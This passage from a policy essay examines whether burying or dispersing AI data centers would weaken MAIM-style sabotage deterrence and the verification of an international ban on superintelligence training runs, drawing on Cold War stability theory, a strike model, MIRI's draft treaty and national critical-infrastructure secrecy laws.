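| Rivals could disable the project | Weakens it for the chips, less for power and cooling | Weakens it against lighter weapons | Weakens it by adding targets |
| Rivals would be willing | Weakens it, because an attack needs heavier weapons | Weakens it somewhat | Weakens it, because one strike becomes a campaign |
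| The target would expect sabotage and hold back | Weakens it if the owner trusts the rock | Weakens it somewhat | Weakens it if the owner expects enough chips to survive |

Burial can remove the fourth step of Delaney's ladder, leaving a large gap between cyberattacks and something close to all-out war. When American bombers struck Iran's buried site at Fordow, Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons. China would find it much harder to fly heavy bombers over an American mountain. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that Americans would know was non-nuclear if China fired it at the United States. If China could damage a buried site only with long-range missiles, American commanders might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war.

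Dispersal also makes an attack harder to present as limited. China might describe the destruction of one remote data center as a limited action and offer to negotiate the next day, but it could not describe strikes on 20 sites in a dozen states that way.

Neither measure protects much against cyberattacks, which Delaney considers the likeliest form of sabotage. But a government willing to bury a data center would probably also disconnect it from the internet and screen its staff. The lower steps could then become harder along with the middle ones.

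Delaney gives his own rough probability that MAIM will happen, in the sense that the threat or use of sabotage delays American AI by at least six months. He puts the chance that China will expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70 percent. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China will carry out effective sabotage, and after that a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down:

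0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25 percent

These probabilities are personal judgments, but they show how much protection could matter. One of Delaney's reasons for doubting that the United States would back down is that it might continue its training in hardened underground data centers or spread it over many sites. If such plans halved the last probability to 30 percent, the total would fall to about 13 percent.

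### Seeing progress and drawing a line

Arnold mainly objects that rivals would misjudge each other's progress even if every data center stood in the open, because better algorithms can make chip counts misleading. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior US officials said they were surprised.

A state could misjudge a rival in two ways. It could see the rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and attack because it thought superintelligence was near. Or it could miss a new model design and do nothing until too late. Arnold expects fear of the second mistake to push states toward the first. Spying, which MAIM needs, could add to the tension because information about a rival's progress can also help the spying state catch up.

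Nuclear tests left much clearer evidence, which aircraft could collect, and nobody has an equivalent way to detect superintelligence. After the first Soviet test, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute. Some senior American officials still doubted the result until they saw corroborating intelligence.

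Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist with or without MAIM. They argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections that would improve visibility. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* describes one possible form of inspection, in which an AI system would examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied.

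Abecassis finds this circular. A state must be able to detect dangerous work before it can credibly threaten to punish that work, but under MAIM it is supposed to gain the means of detection by making the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and add inspections later, which solves the problem only if the espionage is good enough. It may be, while security at AI companies stays weak. Burying a data center would make little difference to this kind of spying, since a stolen email can reveal more about a model than a satellite photograph of the building. Burial would matter more for estimating how many chips the project has.

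Spies would also need to know what to look for. The paper's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and produce better AI systems, which then do the same. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. But automation can increase gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state could keep advancing without ever taking a step big enough to provoke an attack.

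Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive is sufficient. States could also clarify their limits in talks, or through mild sabotage if talks failed.

This answer works better for a power grid than for AI research, because everyone notices a power outage. It also depends on how quickly a recursion would lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years, which would leave time to act. Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for rivals to identify it and respond.

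His alternative is to set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Monitors could check such a limit without understanding the latest models, and an AI agreement would probably use something similar. But an earlier limit makes burial and dispersal more important, because if the agreement bans gathering too many chips, a state can conceal a violation by hiding its chips.

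### Escalation between nuclear powers

China would have to consider how the United States might respond to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration's nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data center would probably be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, in which case the threat of retaliation could stop China from carrying out the sabotage that was meant to deter the United States.

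Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats an objection he first made with RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Mueller. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would grow more suspicious of the other, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Critics also question whether the stakes are high enough to justify such risks. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let any state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks. But Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe. A state that wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might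 still attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defense, because the state seeking total dominance upsets the balance of power. They expect opinion to shift toward their view as governments learn what superintelligence could do, and they note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that states would be tempted to attack in any race to superintelligence, and that an agreed escalation ladder would make the attacks more predictable.

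Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create the temptation to sabotage. Whether it would reduce the danger is less clear, since an escalation ladder helps only if both sides recognize its steps. If the American government lost a training run to a hidden cyberattack, it might treat the loss as an ordinary fault. If it knew that China was responsible, it might see the start of a larger attack, especially if Chinese planners had prepared missile strikes as the next step. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even when nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. Such sabotage may still do the intended damage, but it would be hard to use as a warning.

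### How long strikes on chips would delay a project

Even a successful attack might achieve little if the target could quickly replace its chips. In a quantitative model of strikes on American and Chinese computing power, the strikes delay superintelligence by very roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive delays it by at most three years in every scenario.

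The model measures delay as the extra time a damaged project takes to reach a chosen amount of effective computing power. This measure counts better software as well as more chips, so if a new method halves the computing a task requires, the same chips count double. The model combines a forecast of world chip supply with data on existing clusters and an estimate of how much computing power speeds up software research. On the figures used, China currently has about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, but the model assumes that this will fall to 9 percent by the date of the attack as smuggling, legal imports and remote access to foreign chips decline.

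| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50 to 90 percent of existing computing power | Very short delay |
| Minimal, factories | The leading chip and packaging plants | Peak delay almost ten times as long, but little effect late in the race |
| Medium | Data centers and factories together | Strikes stay effective until later in the race |
| Maximal | 90 percent of computing power at first, then 90 percent of what the target adds each month | Much longer delay |

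Strikes on data centers alone do so little because states are adding chips very quickly. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year, an attacker destroys 90 percent of it, and new chips keep arriving on the old schedule. The country regains its original stock in about 11 months. After three years it has 7.1 times that stock instead of 8 times, which puts it only two months behind schedule.

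If the attacker also destroyed the factories, cutting new supplies by 90 percent, the country would have only 0.8 times its original stock of chips after three years. AI capability would fall behind by less than the number of chips, because software would continue to improve. The attacker would also have to act early in the race, because a strike on a factory does not affect chips already installed, but that is when leaders would have the least evidence that such an extreme step was necessary.

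Under the model, the attacker would need to hit an estimated several dozen targets at least. Mazarr counts hundreds, but the two figures may be compatible because one data center can have several halls and grid connections, each requiring a separate strike. China would face the harder task because it would have more targets to hit and fewer forces able to reach them, and an attack on the factories would cut off chips that its own developers rely on.

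The target could also pool its surviving chips. In the model, the government can give 90 percent of them to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses everything for research. Suppose the leader has 30 percent of a country's computing power before the attack and spends 37 percent of its share on customers, the proportion the author assumes. Its computing power for research, as a share of the national total before the attack, is:

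before: 30 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 19 percent

after a strike that destroys 70 percent: 30 × 0.90 = 27 percent

The leader would have more computing power for research than it had before the attack. On these numbers, the attacker would have to destroy about 79 percent of the country's chips before the leader ended up with less. In the model, pooling nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. A blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could speed up the leading American project if it frightened Washington into pooling.

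These results do not rule out MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can set up a more stable system with verification, and a delay of one to three years could help. But a threat of delay may not persuade anyone to stop. Rehman and his colleagues observe that a state that halts its program voluntarily loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

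### What the model leaves out about protected sites

The model's inputs are the share of computing power that the attacker destroys, whether the attacker also hits factories, whether the strikes continue and whether the target pools its chips. The model has no input for how well a site is protected. Destroying 90 percent of a country's chips therefore has the same effect in the model whether they were in sheds or inside mountains, although destroying them inside mountains would be far harder.

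The argument also relies on the assumption that most chips will stay in a few very large sites. If the owners of 36 large sites divided each among 20 smaller ones, an attacker would have 720 sites to hit. The model shows what would happen if the attacker destroyed most of the sites, but not whether it could.

Pooling makes partial protection surprisingly effective. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the country has put a fifth of its chips in buried sites that survive, and the attacker destroys 90 percent of the rest:

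surviving share = 20 + (80 × 0.10) = 28 percent

share for the leading developer = 28 × 0.90 ≈ 25 percent

The leader would have about a third more computing power for research than before the attack. Without the buried sites, it would have 9 percent of the original national total, less than half of what it had for research before. This calculation assumes that the buried chips still have power and cooling, but an attacker could cut both. The model also doesn't distinguish between destroyed chips and chips that are idle until a transformer is replaced.

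A state could therefore undermine MAIM without burying all its computing capacity, but burying even a fifth would be a large project. The five largest American data centers use about 4,400 MW for computing, and putting a fifth of that underground would take more than four mines of the size planned for Norway's Lefdal mine. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that such facilities are hard to put underground is convincing for a whole gigawatt site, but less so for a protected reserve.

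### The incentive to protect

A rival's threat to attack a state's data centers gives that state an obvious reason to protect them. The strike model's author expects an actual attack to do the same, driving the target to scatter its projects among hardened facilities under military control. Threats and attacks under MAIM could therefore remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protection would be expensive and slow. A developer that put money and time into defenses would have less for research, so the threat of sabotage would hold it back even if nobody carried it out. If the developer hardened its project anyway, while refusing demands for transparency and negotiation, its competitors would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

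The cost may be lower than they suggest. On the Russian consultant's highest estimate, building underground would add about 13 percent to the total cost of an AI data center. At that rate, burying a fifth of a country's chips would add less than 3 percent to the cost of all its data centers. Construction time is a stronger argument than cost, because a company can build a surface hall in months, while digging a new cavern can take years. A state with suitable empty mines would lose less time.

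Hardening alone is also weak evidence of hostile intentions. Russia and the UAE, for example, were responding to drones and missiles, not protecting a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja's own test involves more than hardening, since they describe a state that also refuses to negotiate or open up its sites. A state that put its chips in a mountain and let foreign inspectors count them would not fit that description, though its chips would still be harder to destroy.

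A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay went further, suggesting that states could agree to keep their computing power centralized and not to harden it in certain ways. A state could enforce part of this alone by threatening to attack any large underground data center during construction, when the halls would at least still be empty. But the threatening state would have to know what a tunnel was for, and satellite images of Iran's newest tunnels have not shown their purpose. It might bomb a mine or a military bunker by mistake.

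RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite policy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain by attacking it. Mazarr would combine protection with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. His proposed defenses include hardening, dispersal and spare capacity, but also "hiding" and "concealing" parts of the system.

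Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI. If China followed the same advice, each government would be hiding its own data centers while trying to find the other's. Hardening and dispersal could protect declared sites, but hiding data centers would leave each government less sure of what the other was building.

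## Whether survivable data centers would stabilize an agreement

In the late 1950s, American strategists argued that nuclear bombers and missiles able to survive an attack made both sides safer, because neither would gain much by striking first. The RAND proposals for a more resilient AI industry resemble this argument, which applies much better to some kinds of computing than to others.

### The argument for survivable missiles

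Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that, contrary to common belief, two nuclear powers would not automatically deter each other, because only weapons that survived an attack could deter one. One commentator had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter replied that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, even if the ten stood at separate bases in extremely strong shelters. He also thought the Soviets might strike first because they feared an American attack.

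Wohlstetter did not think dispersal alone would solve the problem. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and one $16 million missile might destroy it. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one. Dispersed data centers have a similar weakness, since a 10 MW site costs about $380 million at Epoch AI's prices and a cruise missile typically costs a few million.

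In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling applied the same reasoning to both sides. He compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in which each man shoots because he thinks the other is about to. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain much by drawing first. An enemy's secure missiles could therefore benefit the United States, because an enemy who did not fear losing them would have less reason to use them early.

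He had worked out part of the mathematics two years earlier. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In the version in his book, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, and the victim loses *h*. If both attack, each gets 0. When a surprise attack succeeds with probability *Q*, a player does better by waiting as long as:

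chance that the other attacks without good reason < 1 − (*Q* × *h*)

If *h* is 0.8 and a surprise attack always works, a player should attack once the chance that the other will attack exceeds 20 percent. If better protection cuts *Q*, the chance that a surprise attack works, to 0.25, the threshold rises to 80 percent, so each side can tolerate far more doubt about the other.

In a statement of 9 May 1972 attached to the *Interim Agreement*, American negotiators made the survivability of both sides' forces a goal for later talks. They also warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, if no fuller agreement on offensive weapons followed within five years.

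A secure nuclear force could embolden its owner as well as reassure it. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay, notes that strategists never agreed on a definition of stability and that Schelling also recommended using nuclear risk to coerce opponents. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, he advised President John F. Kennedy that the purpose of any nuclear strike should be to raise the risk the Soviets perceived, not to win a battle.

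### What a surviving data center can do

Schelling distinguished weapons suited to retaliation from weapons suited to a first strike, and wanted to protect the retaliatory ones. An ideal retaliatory weapon loses nothing by waiting. A missile can sit unused in its silo for years and still deter an attack.

If a data center running a forbidden training run survives an attack and keeps working, its owner may complete the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. SALT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep missiles, so a hardened silo protected something legal. A ban on large training runs more closely resembles the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, under which a protected plant may be making something illegal. The 2026 essay argues that stability between the superpowers could conflict with efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

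Higher limits also affect missiles and chips differently. Schelling imagined a country that needed 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, when each incoming missile had an even chance of destroying one. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker would need just over 200 missiles if the country had 200, more than 800 if it had 400, and more than 2,400 if it had 800. High missile limits could therefore be safer than low ones, because a cheater would have to build many extra missiles to gain an advantage. But a higher limit on chips makes cheating faster, because a state with twice as many chips can finish the same training run in about half the time.

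A simple calculation shows how burial affects a rival's decision to attack. Suppose the rival would lose 100 units if a forbidden run were completed and 10 units by attacking the site. An attack stops the run 90 percent of the time if the site is exposed and 40 percent if it is buried. The rival attacks when the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the loss from attacking.

| Chance that the site is cheating | Site | Expected loss an attack prevents | Rival's choice | Rival's total expected loss |
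|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Exposed | 18 | Attack | 12 |
| 20 percent | Buried | 8 | Wait | 20 |
| 2 percent | Exposed | 1.8 | Wait | 2 |
| 2 percent | Buried | 0.8 | Wait | 2 |

When suspicion is high, burial prevents the attack but leaves the rival worse off, because it must accept a 20 percent chance of a completed run. The rival might respond by leaving the agreement and starting its own project. When inspections have reduced the suspicion to 2 percent, the rival waits whether or not the data center is buried. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a buried data center is much less dangerous to an agreement if inspectors can show what it is being used for.

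Burial could also reduce the pressure on the owner of a dangerous project to rush. The owner of an exposed site has a reason to hurry, since someone may destroy the site before the run is finished, and might skip safety tests to save time. The owner of a well-protected site can slow down or negotiate with less risk of losing it. But nothing obliges the owner to do so, and an agreement that bans the run would require it to stop altogether.

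### Secure computing as a reason to accept limits

The case for protecting data centers is much stronger when their chips do work the agreement permits. A government may depend on those chips to run hospitals and payment systems or to defend its networks against hackers. If it expects to lose them early in a war, it has reasons to strike first, keep a secret reserve or refuse any limit on chips.

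In a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (2005) argued that enemies share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, even if they don't trust each other. He also warned that the same technology could help either side. A reconnaissance satellite might warn a country of an attack or help an attacker choose targets. A register of data centers has the same problem, because the addresses inspectors need would also be useful to a missile planner. A state that can protect its essential computing has less to lose by reporting where that computing is.

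Protection could also let the state manage with fewer chips. Schelling observed that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving. In the same way, a state that needs 100 MW of AI computing after an attack has to start with:

100 MW ÷ 0.4 = 250 MW if 40 percent survives

100 MW ÷ 0.9 ≈ 111 MW if 90 percent survives

With protected sites, the state could accept a cap less than half as high and still meet its needs. The lower cap would also slow any breakout attempt. But the agreement would have to set the cap and the right to protect sites together. If the state buried its data centers and kept all 250 MW, other states would face a large stock of chips they could not easily disable.

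### A draft agreement that gathers chips together

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed treaty text for such a ban. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which other countries might later join.

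Each country would have 120 days to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many small companies and laboratories. Large data centers could stay in place and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

The draft also bars countries from spreading chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the agreement's technical body could order them to use fewer sites. The draft suggests, as an example of adequate access, that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. Countries would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. In a safety or security emergency, they could move the chips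 first and report the move as soon as practicable.

Gathering the chips is meant to make them easier to count. It is also meant to limit breakout, because chips in a few places are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". Scher and colleagues expect the possibility of having chips disabled to discourage cheating. Their draft therefore relies on vulnerability more openly than SALT did, although it has no rule against burying or hardening a declared site. It bans deliberate concealment in much the same words as SALT and doesn't require countries to build data centers away from cities.

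If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a country could take "Protective Actions" to stop the development of superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. The country would need credible evidence, and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other parties would agree not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions, but a government might break that promise if its data center were bombed.

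Under the draft, a challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected site at short notice, needs a consensus of the Executive Council. Either the United States or China could therefore block a visit to its own territory, where inspections matter most. The other country could still use its own intelligence and act without the council's prior approval, but it would know less about the site than if inspectors had visited.

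### A breakout timeline

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, the 150 MW mine described earlier, with about 170,000 H100-equivalents, would reach the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 minutes. A run of that size would finish before anyone could respond, so attacking a data center to enforce the agreement makes sense only against much longer runs.

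Assume instead that a state wants to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the prohibited threshold:

16 chips × 7.3 days × 100,000 ÷ 170,000 chips ≈ 69 days

The table estimates how long other states would need to stop the run. The second step uses the draft's deadlines of five days for an explanation and one day for access, plus two days for the visit. The other times are assumptions. Detection is much slower at an undeclared site. Attacking a buried site takes longer to approve and carry out because it needs heavier weapons or repeated strikes on its power and cooling.

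| Days needed | Declared, surface | Declared, buried | Undeclared, surface | Undeclared, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the violation | 3 | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask for an explanation and inspect | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Decide to attack | 14 | 21 | 14 | 21 |
| Disable the site | 2 | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| **Total** | **27** | **46** | **84** | **103** |
| State of the training run | 39 percent done | 67 percent done | Finished 15 days earlier | Finished 34 days earlier |

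On these assumptions, burying a declared site adds 19 days to the response but still leaves 23 days to spare. Hiding a site adds 57 days, and the response comes too late even if the building is an ordinary warehouse. The result would change if intelligence agencies found the hidden site before the run began.

At a buried site, cutting the power on day 46 might only interrupt the run. If the operator restored power 30 days later, the chips could resume from a saved copy of the model and finish on day 99. To prevent this, the attackers would have to keep the power off or persuade the state to admit inspectors. At an exposed site they could destroy the chips, though the state might move a saved copy to another data center.

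The number of chips matters at least as much as the rock protecting them. A site the size of Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, could complete the same run in about eight days. Even if the site were above ground, the run would finish before the other states had completed the first two steps, which take 11 days. The draft lets countries skip the slower steps in an emergency, but their leaders would then have only days to check the evidence and decide whether to attack. Wohlstetter and Schelling wanted to avoid such hurried decisions.

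On this timeline, the lower cap from the previous example would give other states more time to stop the run, even if the computing were buried. At the same ratio of chips to power, 250 MW of exposed computing could complete the run in about 41 days, and other states would need 27 days to stop it, which leaves a margin of 14 days. If the state buried its computing and accepted a cap of 111 MW, the run would take about 93 days and stopping it would take 46, so the margin would grow to 47 days. But if the state buried all 250 MW, it could finish the run five days before other states stopped it.

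### Stopping chips without bombing them

An agreement would depend less on data centers being exposed to attack if other states could disable the chips inside them. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Another option is to make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. Either method would work as well in an underground data center as in one above ground.

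But a government might find such a switch more frightening than a bomb. A rival could use it without warning at the start of an unrelated war, and a hacker might learn to trigger it. For computing that a state needs in wartime, the switch would restore the vulnerability that burial was meant to remove. The technology also isn't ready, and the draft cites an estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop.

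Keeping the connections between groups of chips too slow for large training runs is a simpler control that can delay a breakout in the meantime. If replacing the network takes a month and inspectors notice on the third day, other states have about four weeks to respond before training begins. The draft would require chips that nobody can monitor adequately to stay switched off, and inspectors would confirm that they do.

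### Which computing to protect

The best candidates for protection are ordinary servers that store records, process payments and run communications, because they matter a great deal to civilians and are of little use for training large AI models. The draft asks countries to keep AI chips separate from unrelated computers where they can, which would let a state bury its banking servers without also burying a possible training site.

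Small clusters that run trained AI models come next, provided that inspectors can visit them and check their network connections. A state could reasonably put enough of them underground to keep hospitals and cyber defenses working during a war. The number of chips should be limited to what those services need, because a large protected reserve could contribute to a breakout from the agreement. Slow connections between clusters would not fully prevent their use in training, since separate clusters can still generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

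These clusters may become harder to classify as AI improves. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. AI systems have since taken on much more of the research at leading laboratories. If the models on a protected cluster can do advanced AI research, inspectors need to know what those models are working on, as well as whether the cluster is training a new model.

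Military computing is more difficult because states will want to protect the systems that run their air defenses but will also resist foreign inspections of them. The draft would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites. That compromise is safest when the site is small. A buried military site with 100,000 chips connected at high speed would be well protected but weakly inspected, and other states would have little reason to believe it was only for defense.

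Large training clusters are the least suitable for burial. A state can still protect them against drones and accidents, and their staff deserve shelters. But if the agreement relies on other states being able to stop a forbidden training run, the state should not put these clusters beyond those states' reach unless inspectors have first disconnected the fast links or installed a reliable way to shut the chips down.

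## Critical infrastructure secrecy and treaty transparency

Many governments legally designate essential assets, including computing, as critical national infrastructure and place them under special protection. Britain added data centers to this category in 2024. Some duties that come with the status, such as keeping backup generators, would not affect an AI agreement, but others lead operators to withhold the locations and plans that treaty partners would ask to see.

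### What designation changed in Britain

On 12 September 2024 the British government designated data centers and cloud services as critical national infrastructure, the same category as energy and water. The ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), presented this mainly as a way for officials to learn more about the industry and its risks. The UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* promised a dedicated team to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies for operators, and help coordinating the emergency services after an incident.

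Britain still had no minimum cybersecurity or resilience requirements for data centre operators in March 2026, according to the UK government's *Data centres*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would introduce some, but it is not yet law. The House of Lords is due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

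The bill would cover data centers with at least 1 MW of computing equipment, or 10 MW if the site serves only its owner. Operators would have to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and manage risks to their service. After a serious incident, they would have to notify Ofcom within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Ofcom could enter the premises, interview staff and impose fines.

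Ofcom's register would be a poor substitute for treaty declarations. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, 1 MW supports about 1,200 H100-equivalents and 10 MW about 12,000, whereas MIRI's draft agreement would cover clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. A developer training models for its own use in a 9 MW building might not have to register. The basic details operators must supply are names and addresses, not chip counts. The bill also exempts services run by the intelligence agencies and those that handle secret government data.

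Foreign governments would have limited access to what Ofcom learned. In October 2026 the British government committed to sharing information internationally only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. China is in none of these groups. If Britain joined an AI agreement with China, it would need a separate legal basis to send declarations to Beijing or an international inspectorate.

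### The European Union and Germany

The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify the operators whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. Member states must tell the European Commission how many they identified in each sector, but the directive does not require a public list of sites. It also lets them withhold any information whose disclosure would harm their essential security interests.

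The directive exempts digital infrastructure, including data centers, from most of its duties because a separate cybersecurity directive covers that sector. It does not exempt electricity companies, so its rules on fences, access and staff vetting can apply to a data center's grid connection even though they do not apply to the server halls.

The directive does allow one form of international inspection. If the host government agrees, the Commission can send a team to an operator that provides an essential service in six or more member states. The team includes experts from the other states the operator serves, with security clearance where necessary, and the operator has to give it access to the relevant facilities and systems. But these visits are advisory, they take place among allies, and the exemption for digital infrastructure applies to them too.

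Germany moved toward greater secrecy in 2026. Its new critical infrastructure law, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), calls for a national strategy that considers what operators should have to publish. The governing coalition went further and agreed to make secrecy the default for selected infrastructure. It also wants to change the European rules that require publication. The SPD-Fraktion, a governing party's parliamentary group, argued that public details make sabotage easier and cited an attack on Berlin's power grid.

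A 2026 Bundestag paper calls for denying potential attackers any access to information about the location and design of critical infrastructure. It also calls for officials to review what is already public and delete it where possible. Under an AI agreement, a state would have to declare the same information about its data centers. The two requirements could still be compatible if Germany gave the information to an inspectorate in confidence, but verification would be impossible if no foreign government were allowed to have it.

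### The United States, China and Russia

The United States has no special designation for data centers. A 2013 presidential directive divided critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including information technology and communications, but belonging to one imposes few duties by itself. Under a 2002 law, companies can voluntarily tell the government about their weak points, and the government must keep the information out of public records. American satellite companies operate under licenses that let the government restrict imaging for national security.

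Under China's 2021 regulations, the authorities in each sector decide which systems are critical and notify the operators, but do not publish a list. Operators must vet people in key security positions, and nobody may probe the systems for weaknesses without permission. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the penalties for operators that neglect their duties. Separate mapping laws require foreigners to obtain approval and work with a Chinese partner before they survey anything, so a foreign inspector would need both to measure a hall with a laser scanner.

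A Russian law in force since 2018 sorts important information systems into three grades and records them in a non-public register. Details of how operators protect these systems can be state secrets. The digital ministry's advice to make data centers less visible from the air goes further, because it would also affect observers outside Russia.

### Which duties conflict with an AI agreement

Much of the secrecy around data centers comes from official advice rather than law. *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, published by NPSA, Britain's agency for physical security, advises owners to share sensitive design details only with people who need them. It also recommends keeping those details off public planning websites and making it hard for hostile visitors to study the site. Customers can still see the security arrangements if they sign a confidentiality agreement,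 so the advice allows controlled disclosure to outsiders.

The advice does not make the sites themselves secret, and British policy would make that difficult. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain has about 2 GW of data center capacity and expects to need 6 GW by 2030. To attract builders, the government has publicly named five zones that can each support more than 500 MW.

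Limits on images could cause more trouble. British law protects "prohibited places", which include certain nuclear sites and land used for defense. A person can go to prison for up to 14 years for inspecting one for a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is harmful to British interests. Inspecting includes looking at photographs, and the offense also covers acts committed abroad.

Ministers can declare a site a prohibited place because of the technology inside it, although critical infrastructure status alone does not make a data center one. If they did this to an AI data center, a foreign analyst who counted its fans in a satellite picture could risk prosecution. An agreement would have to make clear that such counting is lawful.

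| Duty or practice | Effect on an AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Keeping locations secret | Conflicts with declarations |
| Keeping plans and weak points secret | Can conflict with checks for hidden halls |
| Vetting or excluding visitors | Can delay or block inspections |
| Restricting maps and images | Can conflict with satellite monitoring |
| Installing backup power | None |
| Reporting incidents | None; reports may explain a sudden drop in power use |
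| Training staff and keeping spare parts | None |

The conflict over visitors is mostly about timing. Under the European directive, authorities have ten working days to answer a request for a person's criminal record from another member state. MIRI's draft sets a 12-hour standard for reaching a cluster, which leaves no time for that check. A government could meet both standards by vetting a pool of inspectors in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for this by giving each state a list of inspectors and 30 days to reject any of them.

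### How a declaration can help an attacker

The central problem is that the coordinates and plans that let a partner verify a site also help it target the site. Vetting inspectors does not solve this, because even an honest, security-cleared inspector learns where the power enters the building. If the inspector works for a rival government, that government may one day want to bomb the site.

States have some reason to worry about inspections. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. A few weeks earlier, American and British aircraft had bombed Iraqi military and security sites. The inspections had served a real purpose, but the disclosure gave other governments grounds to suspect that inspectors might be collecting targets.

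The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this risk when they exchanged the coordinates of their missile bases under START, each assuming that the other would use them for targeting. They could accept it because enough of their weapons, at sea or dispersed on land, would survive an attack. By contrast, a state with all its AI chips in three known buildings could lose all of them in an attack.

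### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

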